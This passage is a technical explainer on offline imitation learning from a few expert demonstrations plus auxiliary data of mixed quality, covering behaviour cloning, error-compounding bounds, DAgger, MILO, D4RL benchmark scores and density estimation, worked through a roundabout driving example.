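# Learning a policy from a few expert demonstrations and data of mixed quality

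## The setting: a few expert demonstrations and much data of unknown quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it well. The expert may be a person, a group of people or another program (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Older methods need many of these records, called expert demonstrations, but developers often have only a few, along with a much larger amount of auxiliary data. Auxiliary data is recorded behaviour of unknown quality, some of which may be as good as the expert's and much of which is worse. The goal is to learn to act like the expert from both kinds of data.

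Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, give an example from driving, in which a company may have a modest amount of good data from experienced drivers and a great deal of data of mixed quality from ordinary ones. Yaak's March 2025 post, *LeRobot goes to driving school*, describes a similar public dataset, which the company recorded over three years in 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. Driving instructors supply the expert drives, and learners with 10 to 50 hours of experience supply the rest.

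### States, actions and occupancy

One task in that collection is to drive through a roundabout and take the third exit. Ten times a second, the car logs the state, s, which consists of the images from six cameras, the car's speed and its GPS position. It also logs the action, a, which is what the driver does with the pedals, steering wheel, gears and turn signal. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Instructors have such a policy, though they could not write it down. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one drive, so a 20-second pass through the roundabout yields 200 state-action pairs.

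A reward r(s, a) is a number that scores an action in a state, for instance 1 for every tenth of a second in the correct lane and −100 for a collision. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and a value function estimates the return still to come from a given state or state-action pair. The imitation learner has no access to the rewards, but researchers use them afterwards to evaluate the learned policy. For example, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the imitation gap as the expert's expected return minus that of the learned policy.

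Occupancy measures how often a policy visits each state-action pair, usually with less weight on later steps. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating from auxiliary imperfect demonstrations via Adversarial Density Weighted Regression*, define it as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pr is the chance that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all pairs add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, a pair that occurs once in every drive, at the start, has an occupancy of 0.01. If it occurs at step 100 instead, its occupancy is about 0.0037. Yue and colleagues leave out the discount and average over the steps of the trajectory.

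Occupancy depends on both the policy and where its actions lead. A learner driver who brakes late at the give-way line reaches states that no instructor's recording contains. Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and those the learned policy reaches.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to treat them as a prediction exercise: given the state, predict the expert's action. This is behaviour cloning. It chooses the policy that maximizes

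Σ log π(a | s), summed over all pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations.

The logarithm makes the loss large when the policy gives the expert's action a very low probability. The loss on a record is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

Where states and actions are few enough to list, the best policy comes from counting. Li and colleagues give the solution as

π(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s),

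where n(s, a) is the number of records with action a in state s and n(s) is the number of records in that state. (They keep separate counts for each time step.) If the state has no records there is nothing to divide, and their policy picks an action uniformly at random. A wrong pick may lead to more unfamiliar states, so that errors compound. A neural network, which camera images require, extrapolates from states that look similar, for better or worse.

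Weighted cloning multiplies each term of the sum by a weight, so a record with weight 2 counts twice and a record with weight 0 has no effect. According to Li and colleagues, most algorithms for mixed data get their weights from a classifier trained to tell expert demonstrations from other data.

### Why expert data are scarce and other data plentiful

Robotics has the clearest figures on the labor of collecting demonstrations. People usually demonstrate a task to a robot by teleoperation, moving its arms by remote control. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, or 38 episodes. One person recording video of a human doing the same tasks gets about 45 minutes and 214 episodes per hour, but the video contains no robot commands. Gao, Gautam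 and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add setup, calibration, resets and rejected takes to the labor. They also point to diminishing returns from repeated demonstrations in one setting, so collecting more helps mainly if the new demonstrations cover new situations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) treats demonstrating every possible situation as infeasible, even for problems of modest size.

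Auxiliary data, by contrast, accumulate as a by-product of other work. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists undirected play, suboptimal demonstrations, test runs of earlier policies and data from other tasks. The quality of such data can be very low. Gao and colleagues report success rates from AutoRT, a system that proposes tasks for robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Human teleoperators succeeded in 82% of attempts, while hand-written scripts and a learned policy, which need less human effort, succeeded in 21% and fewer than 5% respectively.

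Collections of human demonstrations also vary in quality. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) points out that BridgeData V2, a robot data set with over 60,000 trajectories, contains suboptimal ones. In another data set, robomimic, the six teleoperators are labelled Better, Okay or Worse, with two in each group. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) notes that policies trained on the Better pair's data succeed more often. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) starts from the more common case, in which nobody knows how skilled each demonstrator was.

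### Offline and online methods

An offline method learns from fixed records and never acts in the environment during training. An online method acts during training, so its data include the consequences of its own mistakes. With a real car or a patient, those mistakes cost money and may hurt someone. Some families of methods rely heavily on online access. In the survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, six of the seven adversarial methods, which train a policy against a classifier, are online, while all the behaviour cloning methods that they classify on this point are offline.

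Offline reinforcement learning also works from fixed records, but each record includes a reward. The learner can then estimate which actions lead to high returns, but it risks overestimating the value of actions, especially those absent from the data. In offline imitation, as Yue and colleagues describe it, the learner has no rewards and cannot interact with the environment. It has a small data set from an unknown expert policy and a large one from unknown policies that may be very poor. In *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, Qu, Li and Zhang (2026) allow the expert data to be just one episode, which shows the states but not the actions. Their large data set mixes expert and suboptimal trajectories, with no labels to tell them apart.

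### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the results in this field come from simulated robots. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released *D4RL*, a set of offline reinforcement learning tasks, each with a fixed data set for training and a simulator for testing the resulting policy. They chose simulators because tests on real systems are hard to standardize and estimates of a policy's performance from records alone were too unreliable. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

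| Data set | How Fu and colleagues made or chose it | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium | Runs of a policy whose training they stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | Everything stored during training up to the medium level | about 101,000 to 201,000 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | Equal amounts of expert and weaker data | 2,000,000 |
| Adroit, human | 25 human demonstrations per task | 5,000 to 11,310 |
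| Adroit, cloned | Half human demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them | 500,000 or 1,000,000 |
| Adroit, expert | Runs of a policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 500,000 or 1,000,000 |
| Kitchen, complete | Human demonstrations of all the subtasks in order | 3,680 |
| Kitchen, partial and mixed | Human demonstrations of assorted subtasks | 136,950 each |

In the locomotion tasks, simple simulated bodies such as the one-legged Hopper must move forward. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. In Kitchen, a robot arm must bring several objects, such as a microwave and a kettle, into a required arrangement. According to Fu and colleagues, some trajectories in the partial set solve the whole Kitchen task, but none in the mixed set do. Younis and colleagues describe the two sets the other way round,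 so the distinction is worth checking in the data before relying on it.

D4RL supplies rewards, so imitation researchers have to adapt it. Zhang and colleagues use the three kinds of locomotion data as auxiliary data and add five expert trajectories for each robot. With four robots, this makes 12 tasks. They add up the scores, so expert-level performance on every task would total about 1,200. For Adroit and Kitchen, they use the recorded trial with the highest return as the single demonstration, so they still rely on rewards to choose what to imitate.

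The usual measure is the normalized score:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

On the normalized scale, a policy that acts at random scores about 0 and the reference expert about 100. For example, Fu and colleagues found that behaviour cloning on the medium data for Hopper earned a return of 923.5, compared with 3,234.3 for the expert and about −20 for the random policy, which gives a normalized score of 29.0. Scores can exceed 100, as when cloning the medium-expert data for the same robot scored 111.9. The return that counts as 100 depends on the domain. In locomotion it is the return of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in Adroit that of a policy cloned from human demonstrations and then fine-tuned, and in Kitchen an estimate of the maximum possible.

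Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. For plain behaviour cloning on the human pen data, Fu and colleagues report a score of 34.4, Zhang and colleagues quote 63.9 from an earlier paper, and Younis and colleagues get 56.9 on a version they regenerated with current software. The last score is from the best point in training, a choice they call optimistic. Younis and colleagues also provide new locomotion data, separate from D4RL, with stronger reference experts. Their expert for the two-legged Walker2d earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's expert, so the same normalized score means a higher return on their data.

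### What happens when a learner clones everything

This example uses an invented data set small enough to check by hand. A car waits to enter the roundabout, always in the same state. The driver can pull out at a steady pace (A), creep forward and then go (B), accelerate hard into a gap that is too short (C), or wait for the next gap (D). The expert never takes C.

| Action | Expert's probability | Demonstrations | Auxiliary records | Cloned from the 10 demonstrations | Cloned from all 110 records |
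|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 8 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

Of the 100 auxiliary records, 40 come from the expert, but the learner does not know which. On average, 40 expert records would contain 28 A records, 8 B and 4 D. All 50 C records come from other drivers.

Cloning all 110 records makes C the most likely action, because C appears in 50 of them. The policy got worse even though the auxiliary data added 40 expert records. If C earns a reward of 0 and the other actions earn 1, the expert's expected reward is 1 and the cloned policy's is 60/110, or about 0.55, so the imitation gap is about 0.45.

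More data of the same mix would not close the gap. Li and colleagues prove that in the worst case a gap remains however many records there are, and that it is proportional to the product of the auxiliary share of the data and the shortfall in return of the policy that generated the auxiliary data. In the example these are 100/110 and 0.5, and their product is about 0.45.

### Density, support and coverage

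Cloning only the ten demonstrations avoids C but also misses D, which the expert does take. Density, support and coverage are easy to confuse here.

Density is the estimated probability of an action in a state, or of a state-action pair. The expert's density at D is 0.1. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so the probability of any exact angle is zero. In that case, density means probability per degree.

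The expert's support is the set of actions with non-zero density, here A, B and D. A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so in practice researchers need a threshold for what counts as non-zero. With an accurate model of the expert, a threshold of 0.05 keeps D in the support, while 0.15 excludes it.

A data set's coverage is the extent to which it contains the states the expert would visit and the actions the expert would take. The demonstrations cover A and B, which account for 90% of the expert's choices in this state. The auxiliary records cover all three of the expert's actions, and their 50 examples of C do not reduce that coverage. Zhang and colleagues consider coverage of the expert's states necessary for imitation to succeed.

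So D lies inside the expert's support but does not appear in the demonstrations. An action with probability 0.1 is missing from ten independent records about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A learner with only the demonstrations cannot tell D from C, since both have a count of zero. Adding the auxiliary counts makes the problem worse, because C is five times as common there as D.

The density ratio (the expert's density divided by that of the auxiliary data) would separate C from D, since it is 0/0.5 = 0 for C and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for D. But the learner has to estimate the expert's density from ten records that contain neither action.

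## What the demonstrations miss and whether other data can fill the gap

In the roundabout example, ten demonstrations have a 35% chance of missing D (waiting for the next gap), and it would take 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Missing D doesn't lower the reward here, though, because the policy cloned from the ten demonstrations takes only A and B, which earn the same reward as D. Its imitation gap is therefore zero.

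Missing a whole state is more serious. Suppose a cyclist is already on the roundabout in one drive out of ten. The chance that ten drives include no cyclist is again 35%, and in that case the demonstrations don't show what to do when one appears.

If a state comes up with probability p, the chance that all N demonstrations miss it and the learner then meets it is p(1 − p)ᴺ. This is at most about 0.37/N, because demonstrations rarely miss common states and the learner rarely meets very rare ones. For ten demonstrations the limit is 0.037, and a state with probability 0.1 comes close to it, at 0.035. If there are S possible states, the chance that the learner is in one the demonstrations missed at a given step is at most 0.37 S/N.

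### How errors compound

A drive has many steps, and a mistake at one of them affects the rest. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in 2010, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let the horizon H be the number of steps in a trajectory, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step, and that after its first mistake it never recovers. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs at most the H − t + 1 rewards that remain. The expected loss is then at most

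Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1), for t = 1 to H,

which never exceeds εH².

For the 200-step roundabout drive with ε = 0.001, the sum is about 19 points lost out of 200. If the policy could recover immediately after each mistake, it would lose only 0.2 points. On a drive twice as long, the sum is about 71, nearly four times as much. Yet a policy that matches the instructor's action 99.9% of the time would look excellent in a test on recorded drives.

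The same pattern holds when later rewards count for less. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps and its square is 10,000.

These are worst cases. Ross and Bagnell's example of the quadratic loss has three states and a policy constructed to err at rate ε. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a learner could clone the expert perfectly in that example from a single trajectory. The example therefore does not show how many demonstrations a learner needs.

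### What access to the expert changes

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method that collects the missing examples during training. The learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The learner trains on these labels and drives again. If it brakes late, the next round of training includes how the expert would recover.

How much this helps depends on how well the expert can recover from a single mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures this with a recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. With DAgger, the loss grows with μH instead of H². If each mistake loses 2 points when an instructor takes over afterwards, a learner with an error rate of 0.001 in the states it reaches loses about 0.4 points on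 the 200-step drive. But if one wrong action can cause a crash that ends the drive, μ may be as large as H, and DAgger loses its advantage.

An offline learner cannot use DAgger. Its auxiliary data may well contain the states a late-braking driver reaches, but the actions recorded there are that driver's, not an expert's.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Rajaraman and colleagues replace the error rate with the number of demonstrations, N. They assume that the states are few enough to list, and they allow the expert to follow a different rule at each time step. For a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, cloning has an error rate of order S/N, as in the cyclist example. Multiplying by H² gives an imitation gap of order

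S H² / N.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do during N drives of its own. When a state appears in no demonstration, the learner has no data showing what the expert would do there or where each action would lead.

With 50 states, 200 steps and a tolerable loss of 20 points, the formula gives 100,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. If the learner knows where every action leads, it can use an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues whose gap is at most of order H√(S/N), which lowers the number to 5,000. The algorithm copies the expert in recorded states, and elsewhere it chooses actions that keep its distribution of states close to the expert's.

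According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), the natural ways to avoid the H² are to assume more about the environment or to change how the learner gets its data. Foster and colleagues instead assume more about the policy: the expert's policy is one of K candidates, and K does not grow with the length of the task, as when each candidate applies the same rule at every step. Their learner picks a candidate by minimizing the logarithmic loss used in ordinary behaviour cloning.

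To see why this helps in a simplified case, suppose a deterministic candidate departs from the expert somewhere on a share q of drives. The chance that it agrees with all N demonstrations is (1 − q)ᴺ. With 1,000 candidates and 100 demonstrations, the learner can be 95% confident that every candidate with q above 10% disagrees with at least one demonstration. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the drive. Distribution shift doesn't affect it either, because the candidate and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree.

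For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most

8R log(2K/δ) / N,

where R is the largest possible total reward. If the only reward is one point for a successful drive, R is 1 and the horizon drops out. If each step can earn a point, R equals H and the gap grows with H, not H².

This is compatible with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. When the expert may follow a different rule at each step, every step multiplies the number of candidates, so log K grows with H and the loss is again quadratic. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical work shares parameters across steps. In their experiments with the Walker2d robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap did not grow with the horizon once they normalized the rewards. They acknowledge that their comparison with online methods may not account for practical complications,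 such as the expert's policy not being among the candidates.

The roundabout expert is not deterministic, which makes the guarantee weaker. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, the gap between the learner and an expert who varies their actions shrinks as 1/√N instead of 1/N, and with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H². Rajaraman and colleagues get a faster rate for such experts, S H² log(N)/N, but only for the gap averaged over possible data sets, where a data set with too many A records can offset one with too few.

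### Why continuous actions are harder

The arguments so far depend on how often the learner's action exactly matches the expert's. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, an exact match almost never happens. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples are enough to learn a simple function with an average error of 1/n, but the chance of an exact match remains zero.

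They then ask how fast these small errors grow. Their systems seem forgiving. After a small push, the effect dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, but the learner does not know the dynamics, the rule by which actions change the state. For any algorithm that produces a smooth policy, with no randomness or the same amount in every state, they prove that some such system makes the loss at least proportional to

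1.05ᴴ × (the error achievable on the expert's states),

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. At 200 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000.

The proof uses two systems that the learner has too little data to distinguish. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilize that system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilizes one of the systems, where small errors then grow. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the rewards. If the system is unstable without control, no offline method trained only on expert trajectories can avoid exponential growth in errors.

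This problem can be avoided in stable systems. A policy can execute several actions before observing the state again (action chunking), or its randomness can vary with the state, as in diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step. Plain cloning also works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and executing 4 or 8 actions at a time helped further, but every learned policy ended up doing worse than sending no commands at all.

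*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) reaches a much more favourable result: for systems that contract strongly, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the horizon. This result requires the learned policy to keep the system stable. In the example of Simchowitz and colleagues, the learner cannot verify this because it cannot determine which of the two systems it controls.

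| Analysis | Main assumptions | Growth of the loss with H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate on the expert's states, no recovery | H² |
| DAgger | The expert labels the learner's states, and one mistake costs at most μ | μH |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Listable states, possibly a different rule at each step | H² |
| Foster and colleagues | Deterministic expert among the candidates, one rule for all steps, a reward at each step | H |
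| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, smooth learned policy | Exponential in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

### Auxiliary data as a record of consequences

Knowing the dynamics cut the number of demonstrations in the 50-state example from 100,000 to 5,000, and it would also let a learner rule out unstable policies. Auxiliary data can supply some of this knowledge. For example, a learner can use a record of a novice braking late to learn what happens after late braking, even if it shouldn't copy the novice.

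*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) introduces MILO, a method based on this idea. MILO first trains several neural networks on the auxiliary data to predict the next state from the current state and action. Where their predictions disagree, the data are probably too sparse to rely on, so MILO adds a penalty. It then uses the networks as a simulation in which to train a policy to visit the same state-action pairs as the demonstrations while avoiding penalties. A cloning loss on the demonstrations keeps the policy close to the expert's recorded actions.

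The theory requires the auxiliary data to cover the pairs that the expert visits. Formally, the largest density ratio

c = max d_expert(s, a) / d_aux(s, a)

must be finite, where d is the occupancy. In the roundabout example A has the largest ratio, 0.7/0.3, so c is about 2.3. If only one auxiliary record in a hundred were a D, c would rise to 10, and with no D records it would be infinite. The data need not cover anything the expert avoids.

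Chang and colleagues split MILO's loss into two parts. One comes from errors in the learned dynamics. It grows with H²√c but shrinks as the auxiliary data grow. The other comes from having few demonstrations, and is at most

2H √(log(2F/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs and F is the number of cost functions that the method uses to compare the policy with the expert. More auxiliary data do not reduce this second part, but it grows only in proportion to H. With ten drives of 200 steps, F = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 21 of the 200 points. That figure is optimistic, because the formula treats the 2,000 pairs as independent and successive moments of one drive are not.

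For continuous states and actions, a finite density ratio is a strong requirement. Chang and colleagues instead compare how much the expert and auxiliary data vary in each direction of a feature space. If the expert steers, for example, the auxiliary data must contain some steering, though not necessarily at the expert's exact angles.

The experiments used five simulated robots, with a million auxiliary records for each and very few expert pairs. The policies that produced the auxiliary data earned 25% to 66% of the expert's return. MILO came close to the expert on three robots. With about one trajectory's worth of expert pairs, it also matched the expert on the other two, Walker2d and Humanoid. Chang and colleagues then repeated the test with auxiliary data from weaker policies. The table gives MILO's return as a share of the expert's.

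| Robot | Original auxiliary data | From a policy about half as good | From a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to coverage, but they used the weaker policies' return as a proxy for it. A policy's return can be low even when its data has broad coverage. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, used auxiliary data for weighted cloning and found that broad data, including runs of random policies, gave better results than narrower, near-expert data.

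### Cloning the union of both data sets

Auxiliary data may also contain expert behaviour worth copying. The simplest way to use it is to pool everything and clone, as in the roundabout example, where this made C the most likely action. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, assume that each trajectory comes from the expert with probability η and otherwise from an auxiliary policy. They take the expert to be deterministic and the states to be listable. The gap for cloning the union is then at most of order

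(1 − η)(V_expert − V_aux) + S H² log(N) / N,

where V is a policy's expected return and N now counts all trajectories. Cloning the demonstrations alone gives S H² / N_E, where N_E is the number of demonstrations.

Every trajectory helps reduce the second term of the union bound. The first term is the permanent error from the roundabout example, where it is about 0.45. In Li and colleagues' worst case, the expert's action earns 1 and the auxiliary policy's action earns 0. Cloning treats both labels as equally valid, so it picks the auxiliary policy's action with probability 1 − η.

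If the auxiliary policy is nearly as good as the expert, the permanent error is small and the extra data may be worth using. Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots with one expert trajectory each, and on five Atari games with 50,000 expert frames each. They used two kinds of auxiliary data. The replay data came from the training history of a reinforcement learning agent, and the noisy data included expert trajectories with corrupted actions. The table gives average normalized scores.

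| Tasks and auxiliary data | Demonstrations alone | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, replay data | 38% | 92% |
| Robots, noisy data | 38% | 35% |
| Atari, replay data | 32% | 50% |
| Atari, noisy data | 32% | 27% |

The replay data for the robots contained many expert-level trajectories, because the agents learned quickly. The noisy robot data consisted of ten clean expert trajectories and five with random actions in place of the expert's. Adding this noisy data gave the learner eleven clean trajectories instead of one, but the average score still fell slightly. Results varied widely between robots, with the return rising from 931 to 5,561 on HalfCheetah and falling from 2,468 to 558 on Hopper.

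### Covering states and covering state-action pairs

The noisy trajectories visit the expert's states but contain the wrong actions there. In their earlier paper, Li and colleagues sort auxiliary records by whether the expert would visit the state and whether the expert would take the action.

| | State the expert visits | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's action | Helpful | In between |
| Another action | Harmful | In between |

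For example, suppose all 100 auxiliary records come from the give-way line and show C. They cover the expert's state but contain none of the expert's actions, so cloning the union would choose C with probability 100/110, or 0.91. If the 100 records came from an empty motorway instead, they would cover nothing relevant and do no harm at the roundabout. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the auxiliary policy never visits the expert's states, cloning the union has the same bound as cloning the demonstrations alone.

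That result relies on listing the states and keeping a separate count for each. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so motorway records could still affect what it does at a roundabout. The bound also doesn't account for recovery. A learner with few demonstrations will sometimes stray into states the expert avoids, where a record of someone getting back on course would be useful. Yue and colleagues therefore judge an auxiliary action by the states it leads to rather than by its resemblance to the demonstrations.

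With DAgger, covering the right states is enough, because the expert supplies the action for each one. Offline, the only action available is the one on record, so the coverage conditions concern pairs. MILO needs the expert's pairs in order to learn what the expert's actions lead to. Li and colleagues need them as examples to copy. Their condition is a finite ratio

μ_cov = max d_expert(s, a) / d_aux(s, a),

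where a is the expert's action in s and the maximum runs over all states and time steps. (They write it as μ; it has nothing to do with recoverability.) For a version of cloning that weights records by importance, they prove a gap of order

S H² / (N_E + N_S/μ_cov),

where N_S is the number of auxiliary trajectories, provided that a classifier can separate expert-like records from the rest. Each auxiliary trajectory then counts as 1/μ_cov of a demonstration. The roundabout expert is not deterministic, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the arithmetic is instructive. With a ratio of 2.3, the 100 auxiliary records are worth about 43 demonstrations, close to the 40 that actually came from the expert.

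Yoon and Seo object that this theory assumes the data cover everything the expert does, which is true of few real tasks. Even a large auxiliary data set may not provide this coverage. A million records of motorway driving, for example, would still leave μ_cov infinite at the roundabout.

### Checks to run first

Four simple checks show whether there is a problem for a more elaborate method to fix. The first three require running the policies, preferably in a simulator. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations is a poor substitute because it measures mistakes only in states the expert visits. In the roundabout example, an error rate of 0.001 could mean a loss of either 0.2 or 19 points.

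One test is to clone the demonstrations alone. If the resulting policy performs close to the expert, the auxiliary data can add little. Published results are not a reliable guide to how well cloning will do. Chang and colleagues remark that cloning can imitate the expert on standard simulated robots from a single trajectory, so they gave it scattered state-action pairs to make the task harder. But when Li and colleagues gave it one full trajectory per robot, it averaged 38%.

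A policy that does well in an undisturbed test may fail once something pushes it off course, and repeating the test with noise can reveal this. Yoon and Seo added random noise to the states of simulated robots. On Hopper, the normalized score of plain cloning fell from 95 without noise to 62, 36 and 10 as the noise increased. Their method, which also uses auxiliary data, scored 94 without noise and 62 at the highest noise level.

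One way to test whether auxiliary data help is to clone the expert demonstrations and auxiliary data together, then compare the result with cloning the demonstrations alone. An improvement suggests that the auxiliary data contain useful actions, and a decline suggests that their actions conflict with the expert's. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports both baselines for 11 combinations of robot task and auxiliary data. Adding the auxiliary data improved success in five, reduced it in five and left it at zero in one. On a task of fitting a square peg, success fell from 18.7% to 0% with undirected play data, but rose from 8% to 34% with suboptimal and failed attempts. The kind of auxiliary data clearly matters, although the two tests were not identical, since their demonstrations-only scores differ.

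Varying the number of demonstrations can help show how much of the policy's shortfall comes from missing states. With ten demonstrations, one can train on two, five and ten, using several random subsets of each smaller size because a single subset may happen to include or miss an important state. The S H²/N bound suggests that doubling the demonstrations should roughly halve the gap to the expert, although learning curves need not follow it. A steep improvement means that missing states are a large part of the problem, and that a few more demonstrations may be more worthwhile than a new algorithm. If the curve is flat well below the expert's score, the cause may be something else, such as a network that cannot represent the expert's policy.

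**Distances between states can show whether the auxiliary data cover the expert's states.** For each demonstrated state, one can compare the distance to the nearest auxiliary state with the distance to the nearest state in another demonstration. If the two are similar, the auxiliary data reach the places the expert goes. Counting exact matches does not work in continuous spaces, because two records almost never contain the same state. For camera images, raw pixel differences mean little. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures distance between the features that DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, extracts from the images.

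Yoon and Seo use probabilities instead of distances. They fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the states in each data set and average a state's likelihood under the two mixtures. A low average marks the state as unfamiliar. They designed this to detect trouble while the robot is running, but the likelihood under the auxiliary mixture alone can identify demonstrated states that the auxiliary data lack.

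Where the states are close, the next step is to compare the actions. At the roundabout every record has the same state, so the distance is zero and only the actions can differ. Of the 100 auxiliary records, 40 show A or B, which also appear in the demonstrations. Another 50 show C and 10 show D, neither of which appears in the demonstrations. The comparison flags both C and D, although the expert sometimes takes D.

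## Estimating where the expert acts from the demonstrations alone

The ten roundabout demonstrations show A eight times and B twice, but never C (accelerating into a gap that is too short) or D (waiting for the next gap). A method that scores actions by their resemblance to the demonstrations still has to score C and D.

Counting cannot separate them. If the expert takes the four actions with probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D, the probability of the ten records, in the order in which they occurred, is

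p_A⁸ p_B².

Neither p_C nor p_D appears in this expression. The true expert, with p_C = 0 and p_D = 0.1, would produce these records with probability 0.0023, and so would an expert with the two values swapped. Any estimator that uses only the counts and treats the actions as interchangeable therefore gives C and D the same score. For example, adding one imaginary record of each action, a common way to avoid zeros, gives estimates of 9/14 for A, 3/14 for B and 1/14 each for C and D.

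Most estimators break the tie by assuming that similar states and actions have similar probabilities. Whether that helps depends on what counts as similar.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each record and adds up the bumps. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the formula

p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h), for i = 1 to n.

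Here x is a state-action pair written as a list of d numbers, and x₁ to xₙ are the recorded pairs. K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. The shape makes little difference, according to Chen, but the bandwidth matters a great deal.

Suppose the learner describes each action at the roundabout by the car's peak acceleration, which is 0 m/s² for D, 1 for B, 2 for A and 3 for C. The state is always the same, so d = 1. With a bell-shaped kernel, the ten demonstrations give these densities per m/s²:

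| Bandwidth | D (0) | B (1) | A (2) | C (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 3.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

With a narrow bandwidth, C and D both have a density of practically zero. A wider bandwidth gives C a higher density than D, which is the wrong order, because C is next to A, which has eight records, while D is next to B, which has only two.

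Describing the same actions differently reverses the result. Suppose the learner uses the time gap to the nearest car on the roundabout, which is 1 second for C, 4 for A, 5 for B and 6 for D. With a bandwidth of 1 second, the density is 0.09 at D and 0.004 at C. But a person who picks this feature is adding the knowledge that gaps matter, which the ten demonstrations don't contain.

In theory there is a best bandwidth. Widening the bumps adds a systematic error that grows with h², because they blur the true shape. Narrowing them adds a random error that grows with 1/√(n hᵈ), because fewer records contribute at each point. The best compromise makes h proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), and the typical error then shrinks as n^(−2/(d+4)), a rate that *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) also gives. (Chen prints the same exponent for the squared error, but the tutorial's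 own formulas give −4/(d+4).)

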